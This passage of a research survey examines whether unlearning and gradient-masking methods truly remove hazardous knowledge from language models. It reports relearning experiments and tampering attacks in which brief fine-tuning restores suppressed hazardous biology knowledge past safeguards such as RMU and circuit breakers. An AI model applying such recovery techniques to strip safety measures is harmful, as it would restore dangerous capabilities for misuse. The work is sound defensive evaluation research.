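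All this suggests an objection to relearning tests. If general progress makes every skill cheap to learn, fast relearning should become weaker evidence as models get better. Marosi and Antal's results support the premise. They compare the 60% target with p, the probability that a fully taught model of the same size and background loss gives to legal moves. The difference in log odds is the surplus:

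surplus = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(0.6 / 0.4).

Once the surplus is positive, the acquisition cost in chess is roughly

10^(−0.53 − 1.12 × surplus).

A model that was never taught the skill needs about 2.4% of the tokens it would need from scratch if p is 80%, and about 0.3% if p is 90%. Each unit of surplus cuts this fraction about tenfold in chess and ordinary text, and fourfold in SMILES. At the same surplus, the fraction is about half as large for a model ten times the size.

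The same progress can make a never-taught model fall further behind. As loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the odds ratio between taught and never-taught chess models grew about fourfold. Rathi and Radford saw the same effect in medicine, where hiding medical words set their largest model back so far that an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computation. But a wide performance gap does not guarantee slow learning. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up, and Marosi and Antal put that share below 0.2%.

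The objection is right about raw speed. A rule such as "recovery within 100 steps means the knowledge was still there" may be reasonable for one generation of models and useless for the next. The objection has less force against savings, because general progress also speeds up the control. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the advantage of the unlearned model over the filtered ones grew with model size. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one subject, and the direct comparisons with removed skills stop at models with 300 million weights. The agreement result shows that the advantage can also be close to nothing.

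As models improve, they will eventually learn new skills too quickly for this comparison to work. If a never-taught model learns a skill in two update steps, an unlearned model that was 20 times as fast would need a tenth of a step, which can't be measured. Smaller steps or less data for both models would help. When Marosi and Antal returned only 10% of the replies to check, the never-taught models reached the target in 5 of 13 cases, and the models that had once had the skill did so in 51 of 52. Testing arbitrary facts avoids the problem almost entirely, because general progress doesn't help a model guess an invented person's birthday.

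A harder problem is that a capable model may acquire a skill nobody taught it. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check of a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for fully taught models. Rathi and Radford worry that much larger models could learn a filtered subject from the few examples that slip through, or from material supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could already answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

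## Regions built to hold hazardous knowledge and then deleted

Developers can filter hazardous text out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn from it. They can also let the model learn from the text but direct the learning into reserved weights, which they later delete. Researchers then don't have to search for the knowledge, because training is supposed to have confined it to those weights, and they can check whether it did by retraining the model after the deletion. Lee and colleagues also put facts into a known region, but they tried to unlearn the facts there instead of deleting the region.

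### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked some of these changes depending on the example's topic. The researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on simple children's stories, and their forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added extra neurons to some layers and, on chosen words in the forget-set stories, reduced or reversed learning in those layers' original neurons so that the extra neurons did most of the learning. They then deleted the extra neurons and trained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

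When Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 forget-set stories, the results depended on how much of the forget set had been labelled. With complete labels, the model trained on filtered data resisted relearning best, and routing did no better than RMU once they allowed for the routed model's weaker general performance. With incomplete labels, routing beat even filtering, because filtering leaves every unlabelled forget-set story in the training data.

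They also trained a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 nats on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was greater on general text than on the targeted subject. After 32 steps of repair on web text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two biology papers, the error was still 0.18 nats above its original level for biology but only 0.03 above for web text. This suggests some localization, although retraining on two papers is a very mild test.

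### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained their largest model, which had 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, with biology as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A classifier sorted the articles by topic, and those it labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text.

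They first reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each of the model's 16 blocks. That comes to about 4 million weights, less than 2% of the model. They then divided the text into three groups. The forget group contained every article labelled as biology, the retain group contained a random 10% of the other articles, and the rest counted as unlabelled. Each group had its own training rule:

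| Text | While the model predicts | While the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All weights take part | Only the reserved weights change |
| Retain | The reserved weights are at zero | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights change |

For forget text, the training algorithm calculates changes for all the weights, then discards the changes outside the reserved region. Gradient routing instead blocks the training signal at the neurons' activations, which distorts the signal reaching earlier layers and still lets forget text change the blocked neurons' outgoing weights. The rule for retain text trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero.

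### Why mislabelled text is drawn to the reserved weights

A classifier will miss some biology text, such as a passage on bacteria in an article about a hospital. Masking treats such text as unlabelled, so training on it can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues expected most of the learning to happen in the reserved weights anyway, an effect they call absorption.

Suppose the right word in a biology passage needs 5 more points to become the model's top choice, and the labelled articles have already taught the reserved weights to add 4. When the model trains on an unlabelled biology passage, the reserved weights add their 4 points, so only 1 is left to learn. The other weights therefore get a much weaker training signal than they would if they had to supply all 5. The reserved neurons also learn much of the remaining point, because a neuron's outgoing weights change in proportion to its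 activation, and these neurons are already active on biology.

Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in a 303-million-parameter model. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. When they removed the masks, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But the two languages changed the other weights by about the same amount, so the size of the changes doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in those weights. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes also matters.

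They then measured how much Spanish had leaked into the other weights. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by this definition. In models of this size, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. However, this measure uses the prediction error just after the deletion, so it would miss any knowledge of Spanish that was still in the model but hidden.

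### Relearning biology after the deletion

To look for hidden knowledge in the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters and with RMU applied to a model trained on everything. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They fine-tuned each model on half biology and half other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model.

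| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

With the strictly filtered model as the never-taught control, savings were 86% for RMU and zero for masking. To relearn, the masked model needed about two thirds as much biology as the whole training dataset contained, which was about 137 million tokens.

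The deleted region probably didn't grow back during this retraining, because Shilov and colleagues had zeroed both the incoming and the outgoing weights of the reserved neurons and attention heads. Retraining must therefore have stored the biology in the remaining weights. This refutes the no-substitute claim for the region, but it doesn't count against the storage claim, because the knowledge returned so slowly.

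The masked model was also slightly worse than the filtered ones on general knowledge, and a weaker model might learn anything more slowly. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched the masked model's general performance. In this comparison, the masked model needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, and it was behind the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps.

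This is good evidence that the weights outside the region held about as little knowledge of biology as the weights of a model trained without the biology articles. It doesn't show that they held none, because the weakly filtered model was still trained on some biology in articles on medicine and other subjects.

The masked model's error on biology also fell faster at first than that of the matched weakly filtered model, and then the two errors followed the same curve. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the deletion had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially. The early improvement may also have been repair of damage caused by the deletion. Just after the deletion, the masked model was worse at biology than either of the fully trained filtered models. It is very unlikely to have contained less knowledge of biology than the strictly filtered one, so some of its error probably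 came from damage.

A more serious problem is that the reserved region may never have held much biology. Even before the deletion, the masked model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model would after 15% of the training. It therefore relearned slowly partly because it had never learned some of the biology in any region.

Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per block and some shared weights that could learn from biology text. This model reached the equivalent of 70% of ordinary training before the deletion and 12% after it, compared with 5% for filtering. It is a better example of a skill that sits mostly in one region, but more of the skill remained outside that region. They don't describe a retraining test for this version.

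### Tests on larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests, training models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They added a small module to every feed-forward layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module, but trained the shared weights only some of the time.

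After their modules were deleted, the models were retrained on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeated up to 200 times. Before and after retraining, the results at every size were close to those of filtered models. Larger models resisted retraining more, but this is partly a result of the test's design, because the training data grew about a hundredfold with model size while the retraining sample stayed the same. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

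The most informative experiment for localization used a much smaller model, trained on children's stories. Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the removed topics could also train the shared weights. They expressed performance as the share of ordinary training that would give the same result. When such text never trained the shared weights, performance on the removed topics was 0.69 after deletion and 0.78 after retraining. When it always did, the figures were 0.89 and 0.97, so retraining restored nearly everything. Both versions had modules that were deleted in the same way, so confining the knowledge to the modules probably limited the recovery.

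Both kinds of masking described so far require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move hazardous knowledge into a removable region of models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models with up to 35 billion weights. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

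Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, copied from those that the router favoured for hazardous text. They then trained the models so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and the router, while the models had to process general text without the new experts. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used RMU to suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge. The table shows percent accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning in the last row used 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding the life sciences.

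| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Deleting the new experts removed only about a third of the measurable knowledge from Qwen3.5, and RMU hid most of the rest. Fine-tuning on unrelated text then returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to the level of knowledge they had shown after the deletion alone.

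Jin and colleagues emphasize a better result, in which Qwen3.5 ended at 42.8% after the same fine-tuning. They got it by fine-tuning the model with the new experts in place and deleting them afterwards. A developer can do that before release, but someone who fine-tunes the released model starts without those experts, as in the last row of the table.

The new experts did hold specific knowledge. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of original experts at random from Intern-S2, accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 78.9%. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, which they take as evidence that those experts stored the knowledge. Like the grafting experiment of Panigrahi and colleagues, this shows that the region was sufficient when added to the rest of the model. The recovery to 63.0% without those experts shows that much of the knowledge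 was also stored elsewhere.

### Slow relearning without a region

If confining a skill and deleting its region makes relearning slow, it is tempting to conclude from slow relearning that a skill was confined. But retraining can be slow for two different reasons. Suppose that each step closes a small fraction c of the gap between a model's current skill and full skill. Reducing the gap from d₀ to d₁ then takes about

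ln(d₀/d₁) / c

steps. Deleting knowledge makes the starting gap d₀ larger, while anything that makes the weights respond less to the retraining data makes c smaller. A model that has lost the whole skill (d₀ = 1) and has c = 0.01 needs about 230 steps to reduce the gap to 0.1. A model that has kept half of the skill (d₀ = 0.5) but has c = 0.005 needs about 320. The second model relearns more slowly even though it knows more.

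*DETER* provides the best current example of slow relearning without a region reserved for medical knowledge. Its suppression method removes medical documents from ordinary training, then takes one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 training steps. The ascent steps can change any weight in the model.

In models with about a billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical research articles as well as an unfiltered one after retraining on 100,000 tokens. A filtered model that had also gone through RMU needed 150,000, and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. If slower relearning meant better localization, medicine would be better localized in the suppressed model than in any of the masked ones, which relearned only as slowly as the filtered model.

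In models with 113 million weights, suppression slowed relearning even when the researchers left medical documents in the ordinary training data, though combining suppression with filtering worked better. The researchers don't know why. The suppressed models may contain less medical knowledge, or they may organize their knowledge in a way that makes medicine harder to add.

The resistance was also limited. The 2.09 million tokens were only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining, and every model in the study eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. On medical questions, the largest suppressed model ended up scoring the same as a model trained without medical words.

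The filtered model in *DETER* needed 100,000 tokens to catch up with the unfiltered one, while the models of Shilov and colleagues needed at least 85 million to reach their target. Much of this difference probably comes from the models used as targets. Shilov and colleagues used one trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles that they used for retraining. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had learned its medicine from web pages, so its performance at predicting research articles was easier to match. Relearning speeds can therefore be meaningfully compared only between models in the same study.

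Other methods aim mainly to slow relearning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced an early one, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. They reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But Jin and colleagues point out that the suppressed knowledge remains in the released model's weights.

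Defences of this general kind have performed poorly in later tests. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests open models against nine kinds of tampering, reports that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that outside testers have found the best defences last only several hundred. A model can therefore seem to have lost a skill permanently only because nobody has tried the right retraining settings.

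A newer method can reduce c directly. Many neurons have an activation function that is almost flat for strongly negative inputs, so the training signal that passes through them at such inputs is close to zero. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes the method, which trains on the forget set to see which neurons' inputs rise, then pushes those inputs far below zero. This picks out a region that the model would use to learn the skill, which need not be where any existing knowledge is stored.

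Shilov and colleagues' control for general ability doesn't fully rule out an effect of this kind, because it matched the models' general performance before retraining but not how quickly they could learn. Teaching all the models an unrelated subject would help. If a masked model learned it as fast as the filtered ones, its slow relearning of biology would probably not come from a general difficulty in learning. Even that check could miss resistance specific to biology. Roland and colleagues' experiment, which varied access to the shared weights, is stronger evidence of localization because it changed where the model could store the knowledge and then measured how much came back.

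## How recoverability should count in a claim that a region is necessary

When a skill returns after pruning, a single retraining run can't show why. Retraining three other models with the same data, learning rate and number of steps removes much of the ambiguity. The first is the original, unpruned model. The second is a control that was never taught the skill, with the same region set to zero. The third is a copy of the original with a random region of equal size removed. This random region should take the same share of weights from each layer, since Lo and colleagues' random pruning probably did extra harm by removing half of the embedding layer.

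The result also depends on whether the region stays at zero during retraining and whether the test uses facts that the retraining left out. The table covers the four explanations for the skill's return and two effects that can look like a return.

| Explanation | Test | Result that points to it | What an author may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge hidden inside the region | Hold the region at zero while retraining | The skill returns after unlearning but not after zeroing | The recovered skill depends on this region |
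| Copy outside the region | Hold the region at zero, retrain on some independent facts, test the others | The other facts return to well above the never-taught control's score | The region did not hold all the information |
| Rebuilt from related knowledge | Retrain a never-taught control with the same general ability | The control learns the skill about as fast | Other weights can learn the skill, but there is no sign that they already had it |
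| Taught anew by the data | Retrain the control and, where possible, test independent facts | The control reaches the same score, and facts left out stay at the guessing level | The same |
| Repair of general damage | Remove a random region of equal size | The skill falls and recovers about as much | Losing this many weights harms the skill, whichever they are |
| Practice with the test format | Retrain the original model | The original gains about as much | The gain is not a sign of recovered knowledge |

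Judging a claim about location doesn't require knowing whether retraining rebuilt the skill or taught it afresh, because both support the same conclusion. The first row supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. If the skill can't return without the region, the region may have stored it or may only have read out facts stored elsewhere.

Researchers can use pruning without retraining to support the claim that a region is necessary when the remaining weights are fixed. If removing a random region does much less harm, they can also claim that the region they studied matters more than most.

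No number of failed attempts can prove the no-substitute claim, so authors whose model didn't recover should write only that they could not restore the skill with a stated amount of data at stated learning rates.

The storage claim needs the most support. The intact model must have had the skill, which was only partly true of the masked model that Shilov and colleagues trained. Zeroing the region must remove the skill, and the pruned model must then relearn it no faster than the never-taught control. Even then, an author can write only that there was no sign of the skill outside the region.

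If retraining fails to revive a skill after pruning, that is weak evidence that the pruned region was necessary unless the same retraining would have revealed a surviving skill. In the linear network described earlier, holding the pruned weights at zero made the untouched items worse even though every association was spread over all the weights. A good check is to run the same retraining on a model known to contain the skill, like the one Deeb and Roger built to hide birthdays, and see whether the skill returns.

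### The same retraining for a model that never knew

In November 2026, Luong and Chen used a control that got the same retraining as their unlearned models. They started with a version of Llama-3.2-1B that had learned the profiles of TOFU's 200 invented authors, and used a range of unlearning methods to make it forget ten of them. The control had learned only the other 190. They then retrained each unlearned model on five of the ten authors and tested it on the other five. The retraining was one pass through 100 questions, or about 13 update steps.

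They scored the models on extraction strength, as Lee and colleagues did, and on text overlap, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Even the control scores above zero on both, because a model can often guess the end of a sentence and the answers share stock phrases.

| Model | Extraction strength | Text overlap | Distance from control after retraining |
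|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.684 → 0.316 | 0.831 → 0.537 | 0.214 |
| Never taught | 0.060 → 0.070 | 0.372 → 0.353 | |
| RMU | 0.029 → 0.195 | 0.116 → 0.436 | 0.104 |
| NPO | 0.071 → 0.076 | 0.288 → 0.321 | 0.019 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.029 → 0.085 | 0.000 → 0.290 | 0.039 |

The distance is the average of the two gaps between a model and the control, measured after both have been through the retraining. If E is extraction strength and O is text overlap, then

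distance = (|E_model − E_control| + |O_model − O_control|) / 2.

For RMU this is (0.125 + 0.083)/2 = 0.104, and for NPO it is (0.006 + 0.032)/2 = 0.019.

Before retraining, RMU's extraction strength was lower than both NPO's and the control's. This made RMU look like the better method, but a model not trained on an author can still finish some of the answers, so a score of 0.029 is a sign of active suppression. Thirteen steps of training on other authors undid much of that suppression. In all, four methods scored exactly 0.029 before retraining, and their scores ranged from 0.078 to 0.195 afterwards.

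Comparing the models with the control before retraining would have put NPO (at a distance of 0.048) ahead of RMU (0.144), but it would have wrongly put UNDIAL ahead of NPO. UNDIAL, a method that lowers the score of each memorized word by a fixed amount, was slightly closer to the control than NPO before retraining (0.038) but much further away than NPO afterward (0.049).

The original model shows why the recovery rate needs an equally retrained original. Learning about five authors made it forget much of what it knew about the other five, and its extraction strength fell from 0.684 to 0.316. RMU's final score of 0.195 is only 29% of the first number but 62% of the second. Subtracting the control's score from both removes the part that any model could guess:

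share surviving = (unlearned − control) / (original − control).

After retraining, this is (0.195 − 0.070)/(0.316 − 0.070), or about 51%, for RMU and about 2% for NPO.

The distance doesn't distinguish a model that does worse than the control from one that does better. Most of gradient ascent's distance comes from answers that were still worse than the control's, which suggests damage more than surviving knowledge. A test for surviving knowledge should keep the sign of the difference.

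Stronger retraining can also hide the difference the test is meant to measure. Luong and Chen repeated the test with up to three passes and twice the learning rate. A method called SatImp had removed very little, and its distance was 0.198 after the standard retraining but only 0.024 after the strongest, because by then even a model that had forgotten nothing would have lost much of its knowledge of the five test authors. The retraining should be strong enough to undo suppression but mild enough to keep the original and the control far apart.

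These results show that the RMU model still contained information about the forgotten authors. For the NPO model, they show only that this retraining revealed almost no sign of such information. The test covered five authors, with one unlearned model per method. The model had learned the facts by fine-tuning, which often makes them easier to remove. The test also provides no evidence about where the facts were stored, because the unlearning methods could change weights throughout the model.

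Luong and Chen's own method, SHIFT, came closest to the control, with a distance of 0.008, without using any information about where the facts are. It makes a temporary copy of the model, moves the copy's weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning, and briefly retrains the copy on the retain set. This restores most of what the retain set supports, so the copy mainly lacks what only the forget set had taught. SHIFT then trains the real model towards an extrapolated version of the copy's changed predictions. It needs the weights from before the model learned the facts, so it can't be used for most knowledge from pretraining.

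### Models that have little to recover

A model that has forgotten nothing and a model that no longer works can both look resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* shows both cases in eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It measures how unlearning changed each weight's sensitivity to a given set of texts, defined as

F_i = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²,

where L is the prediction error and θ_i is the weight. The shift is the size of the change in all the F_i, as a percentage of their original size. The table compares the shift on hazardous text and on ordinary Wikipedia text with the accuracy that retraining restored on WMDP.

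| Unlearned models | Shift, hazardous text | Shift, general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed (3 methods) | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but still working (5 methods, including RMU and NPO) | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Ruined (3 methods, including gradient ascent) | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

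Six of the eleven models regained almost nothing. Three of them had never lost the knowledge. The other three could no longer answer any kind of question, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text (roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step) had grown at least a hundredfold.

The rank correlation of 0.65 given earlier compares the shift on hazardous text with the accuracy regained across all eleven models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes the association as stronger among the eight models that still worked, where the ordinary correlation was 0.76. But the rank correlation for those eight was 0.68, so most of the apparent increase comes from using a different kind of correlation. The eight still include the three models that had hardly changed. Among the other five, the model with the largest shift had lost only 9% of its accuracy on the hazardous questions,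 so it had little to regain.

The shift on general text is more useful because it shows which models were ruined, though an ordinary test would have shown this too. Studies that report resistance to relearning should therefore also report general ability before and after retraining.

Researchers should also report the scores before and after retraining, not only the change. *Distance Is Not Enough* includes a control that adds random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B. The noise lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and retraining lowered it further to 53.5%. A model that had lost some of the knowledge to pruning went from 42.9% to 41.7% after retraining. Judged by the change alone, the noisy model looks more resistant to relearning, although it had lost almost none of the knowledge.

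### How the retraining settings change the answer

*Distance Is Not Enough* also shows how much a result can depend on the retraining. Its main method, forget-retain pruning, zeroes the feed-forward weights that seem to matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. In one set of tests, the task was to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 invented authors. The models were then retrained at different learning rates for one pass over all 200 authors, including those 20. The table shows extraction strength.

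| Learning rate | Never taught | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

RMU appeared to be the most resistant of the three methods at the lowest learning rate, but by far the least resistant when that rate was doubled. At the highest rate, the methods look alike because retraining damaged every model. The training algorithm mattered just as much. At the highest rate, plain gradient descent left RMU at 0.035, while Adagrad, another common algorithm, raised it to 0.597.

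The choice of data had a similar effect. Retraining the RMU model on only the authors it should remember brought it to 0.039, and on only the forgotten authors to 0.038. Using both gave 0.461, although this also meant more update steps. Another RMU version of the same model in the paper reached 0.291, 0.420 and 0.701 under the same settings, so even two models unlearned with the same method can respond very differently to the same data.

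With more training, models recover removed knowledge, but a model that never had it can also learn it. After ten passes, RMU reached 0.999, NPO 0.820 and the pruned model 0.752, but the never-taught control also reached 0.365 because the data contained the answers. RMU exceeded the control's score within one pass and NPO within five, while the pruned model took more than five, so its savings relative to the control's ten passes were under 50%. If the target is instead the control's score after five passes (0.126), the pruned model took between one and two, and its savings were 60% to 80%. A savings figure is therefore incomplete without its target score.

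A study that claims resistance to relearning should therefore search over learning rates, algorithms and data, and report the most successful recovery. It should run the same search on the control, because picking the best of many attempts raises every score a little. It should also report the sampling error. Deeb and Roger estimate theirs at up to 5.5 percentage points, with two test sets of 157 questions each.

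These experiments also help with the retraining test that Pochinkov and Schoots did not run. *Distance Is Not Enough* applied their neuron-pruning method to the same 20 authors, then retrained the model only on the other authors, so the retraining data contained none of the missing answers. With their method, extraction strength rose from 0.131 to 0.200 after retraining. With forget-retain pruning, it rose from 0.062 to 0.100, while the never-taught control stayed at about 0.06.

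Repair of general damage can't explain scores above those of an undamaged model that was never trained on information about the authors. Some of that information must have survived outside the pruned weights, so those weights did not hold all of it. It is less clear that the other weights held a working copy of the skill. The paper doesn't mention keeping the pruned weights at zero, so relearning may have restored part of the skill in them.

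### Where knowledge was stored and what it costs to recover

For hazardous knowledge, the location matters less than what someone could get the model to do. Suppose a developer deletes a region that held all of a model's knowledge of a dangerous technique, but anyone can teach it again in an afternoon. The developer was right about where the knowledge was stored, but the model is still unsafe to release. Knowledge could also be spread over the whole network and still be too hard for anyone to recover once removed.

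A test of where knowledge was stored should use retraining data that doesn't teach that knowledge, and should keep the region at zero. A separate test of how easily the knowledge can be recovered should use the best data available and let every weight change. It doesn't matter in this second test whether the model remembers the knowledge or learns it again. Quick recovery there is a safety concern, but it is weak evidence against the claim that the region stored the knowledge.

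Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of recovery methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompts designed to elicit it and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations. The table shows percent accuracy on the biology part of WMDP and a score out of ten for the quality of the model's ordinary written answers.

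| Model | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

(Representation rerouting is the technique behind circuit breaking.)

Every method that left the model useful could be reversed by more than 30 points. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored over 25 points. Only TAR resisted reversal, but it had left the model barely able to write, so its resistance means little.

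Che and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never been taught the knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on hundreds of millions of tokens of biology papers. 128 examples are therefore very unlikely to have taught so much. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning, though the experiment can't show which weights held it.

Fine-tuning may also be a useful test for models whose weights stay private. In 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a prompt attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers could not see, in 60 of the 65. Recovery by fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract. All 65 models were made from the same original model,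 so the pattern may not hold for others.

### What developers test before release

Some developers now fine-tune their own models for harmful purposes before releasing the weights, to estimate the worst the models could do. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning raised performance, especially in biology, but on average left the model below o3, a closed OpenAI model. It concludes that the release might add some new biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do.

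This test measures how much effort recovery takes and what the recovered model can do. It doesn't depend on whether the knowledge was hidden in the model or learned during fine-tuning. It also compares the result with what people can already get elsewhere, which isn't needed in a study of where a skill is stored. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one test of practical biology, and that other open models did about as well.

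The practice has not been universal. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that malicious fine-tuning can make open models dangerous. It argues that capability tests before an open release should have a lower alarm threshold than those for a closed model, because the developer has so little control afterwards. The framework is a joint proposal by the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. The UK institute's part in Che and colleagues' study shows government interest in tampering tests, but the study was a research project, not a routine check on new releases.

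### Erasure or a high enough cost

In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing the output is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge is "true forgetting", which they define as equivalence to a model trained without the forget set. They found no method that reliably achieves it.

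The best argument for this view is that nobody can take back an open release. As Tse and colleagues note, one person who strips out the safeguards can pass the altered model to everyone else. The relevant cost is therefore that of the cheapest recovery anyone ever finds. A tester who recovers the knowledge for $200 shows that this cost is at most $200, but testing can't set a lower limit, because someone else may succeed for $200 even after a tester has spent $20,000 and failed.

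Deeb and Roger, who proposed the definition of erasure in terms of mutual information, accept that it may be stricter than safety requires, since making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient. But they worry that people tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach, so they consider erasure the safer target. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that resistance to tampering should itself be a priority, which fits better with the view that what matters is how hard the knowledge is to recover.

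The two views differ less than they seem to, because erasure doesn't make recovery impossible. Someone with the right data can teach the knowledge to a model that never had it, so erasure can at most make relearning as hard as learning for the first time. For O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, that took substantial training. Marosi and Antal's models picked up the chess skill in only two update steps, so erasing a skill like that wouldn't protect anyone.

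A reasonable standard for open releases has two requirements. First, recovering the knowledge should take at least as many resources as teaching it to a model of similar ability that never learned it. The developer should test this by searching for attacks as widely as it can, which is about as close as anyone can get to testing erasure in a large model. Second, teaching the knowledge should take enough resources to deter the people the developer is worried about. Judging this requires knowledge of the world as well as the model, and the judgement needs revisiting as models get better at learning.

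The hard case is a method that keeps the knowledge in the weights but makes recovering it take more training than teaching it from scratch. There would be no safety reason to prefer erasure if that measurement were reliable, but it holds only until someone finds better retraining settings, and outside testers have repeatedly found them within months or years of a defence's release. It therefore seems wise not to rely much on the extra training needed when the weights are public. For a closed model, requiring a lot of retraining may be enough, because the developer can restrict fine-tuning, watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

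Neither part of this standard requires a developer to know where the knowledge was. Finding the region may make the knowledge easier to remove, particularly if the region can be deleted. But even a good map of where the knowledge seemed to be shouldn't replace an attempt to recover it.
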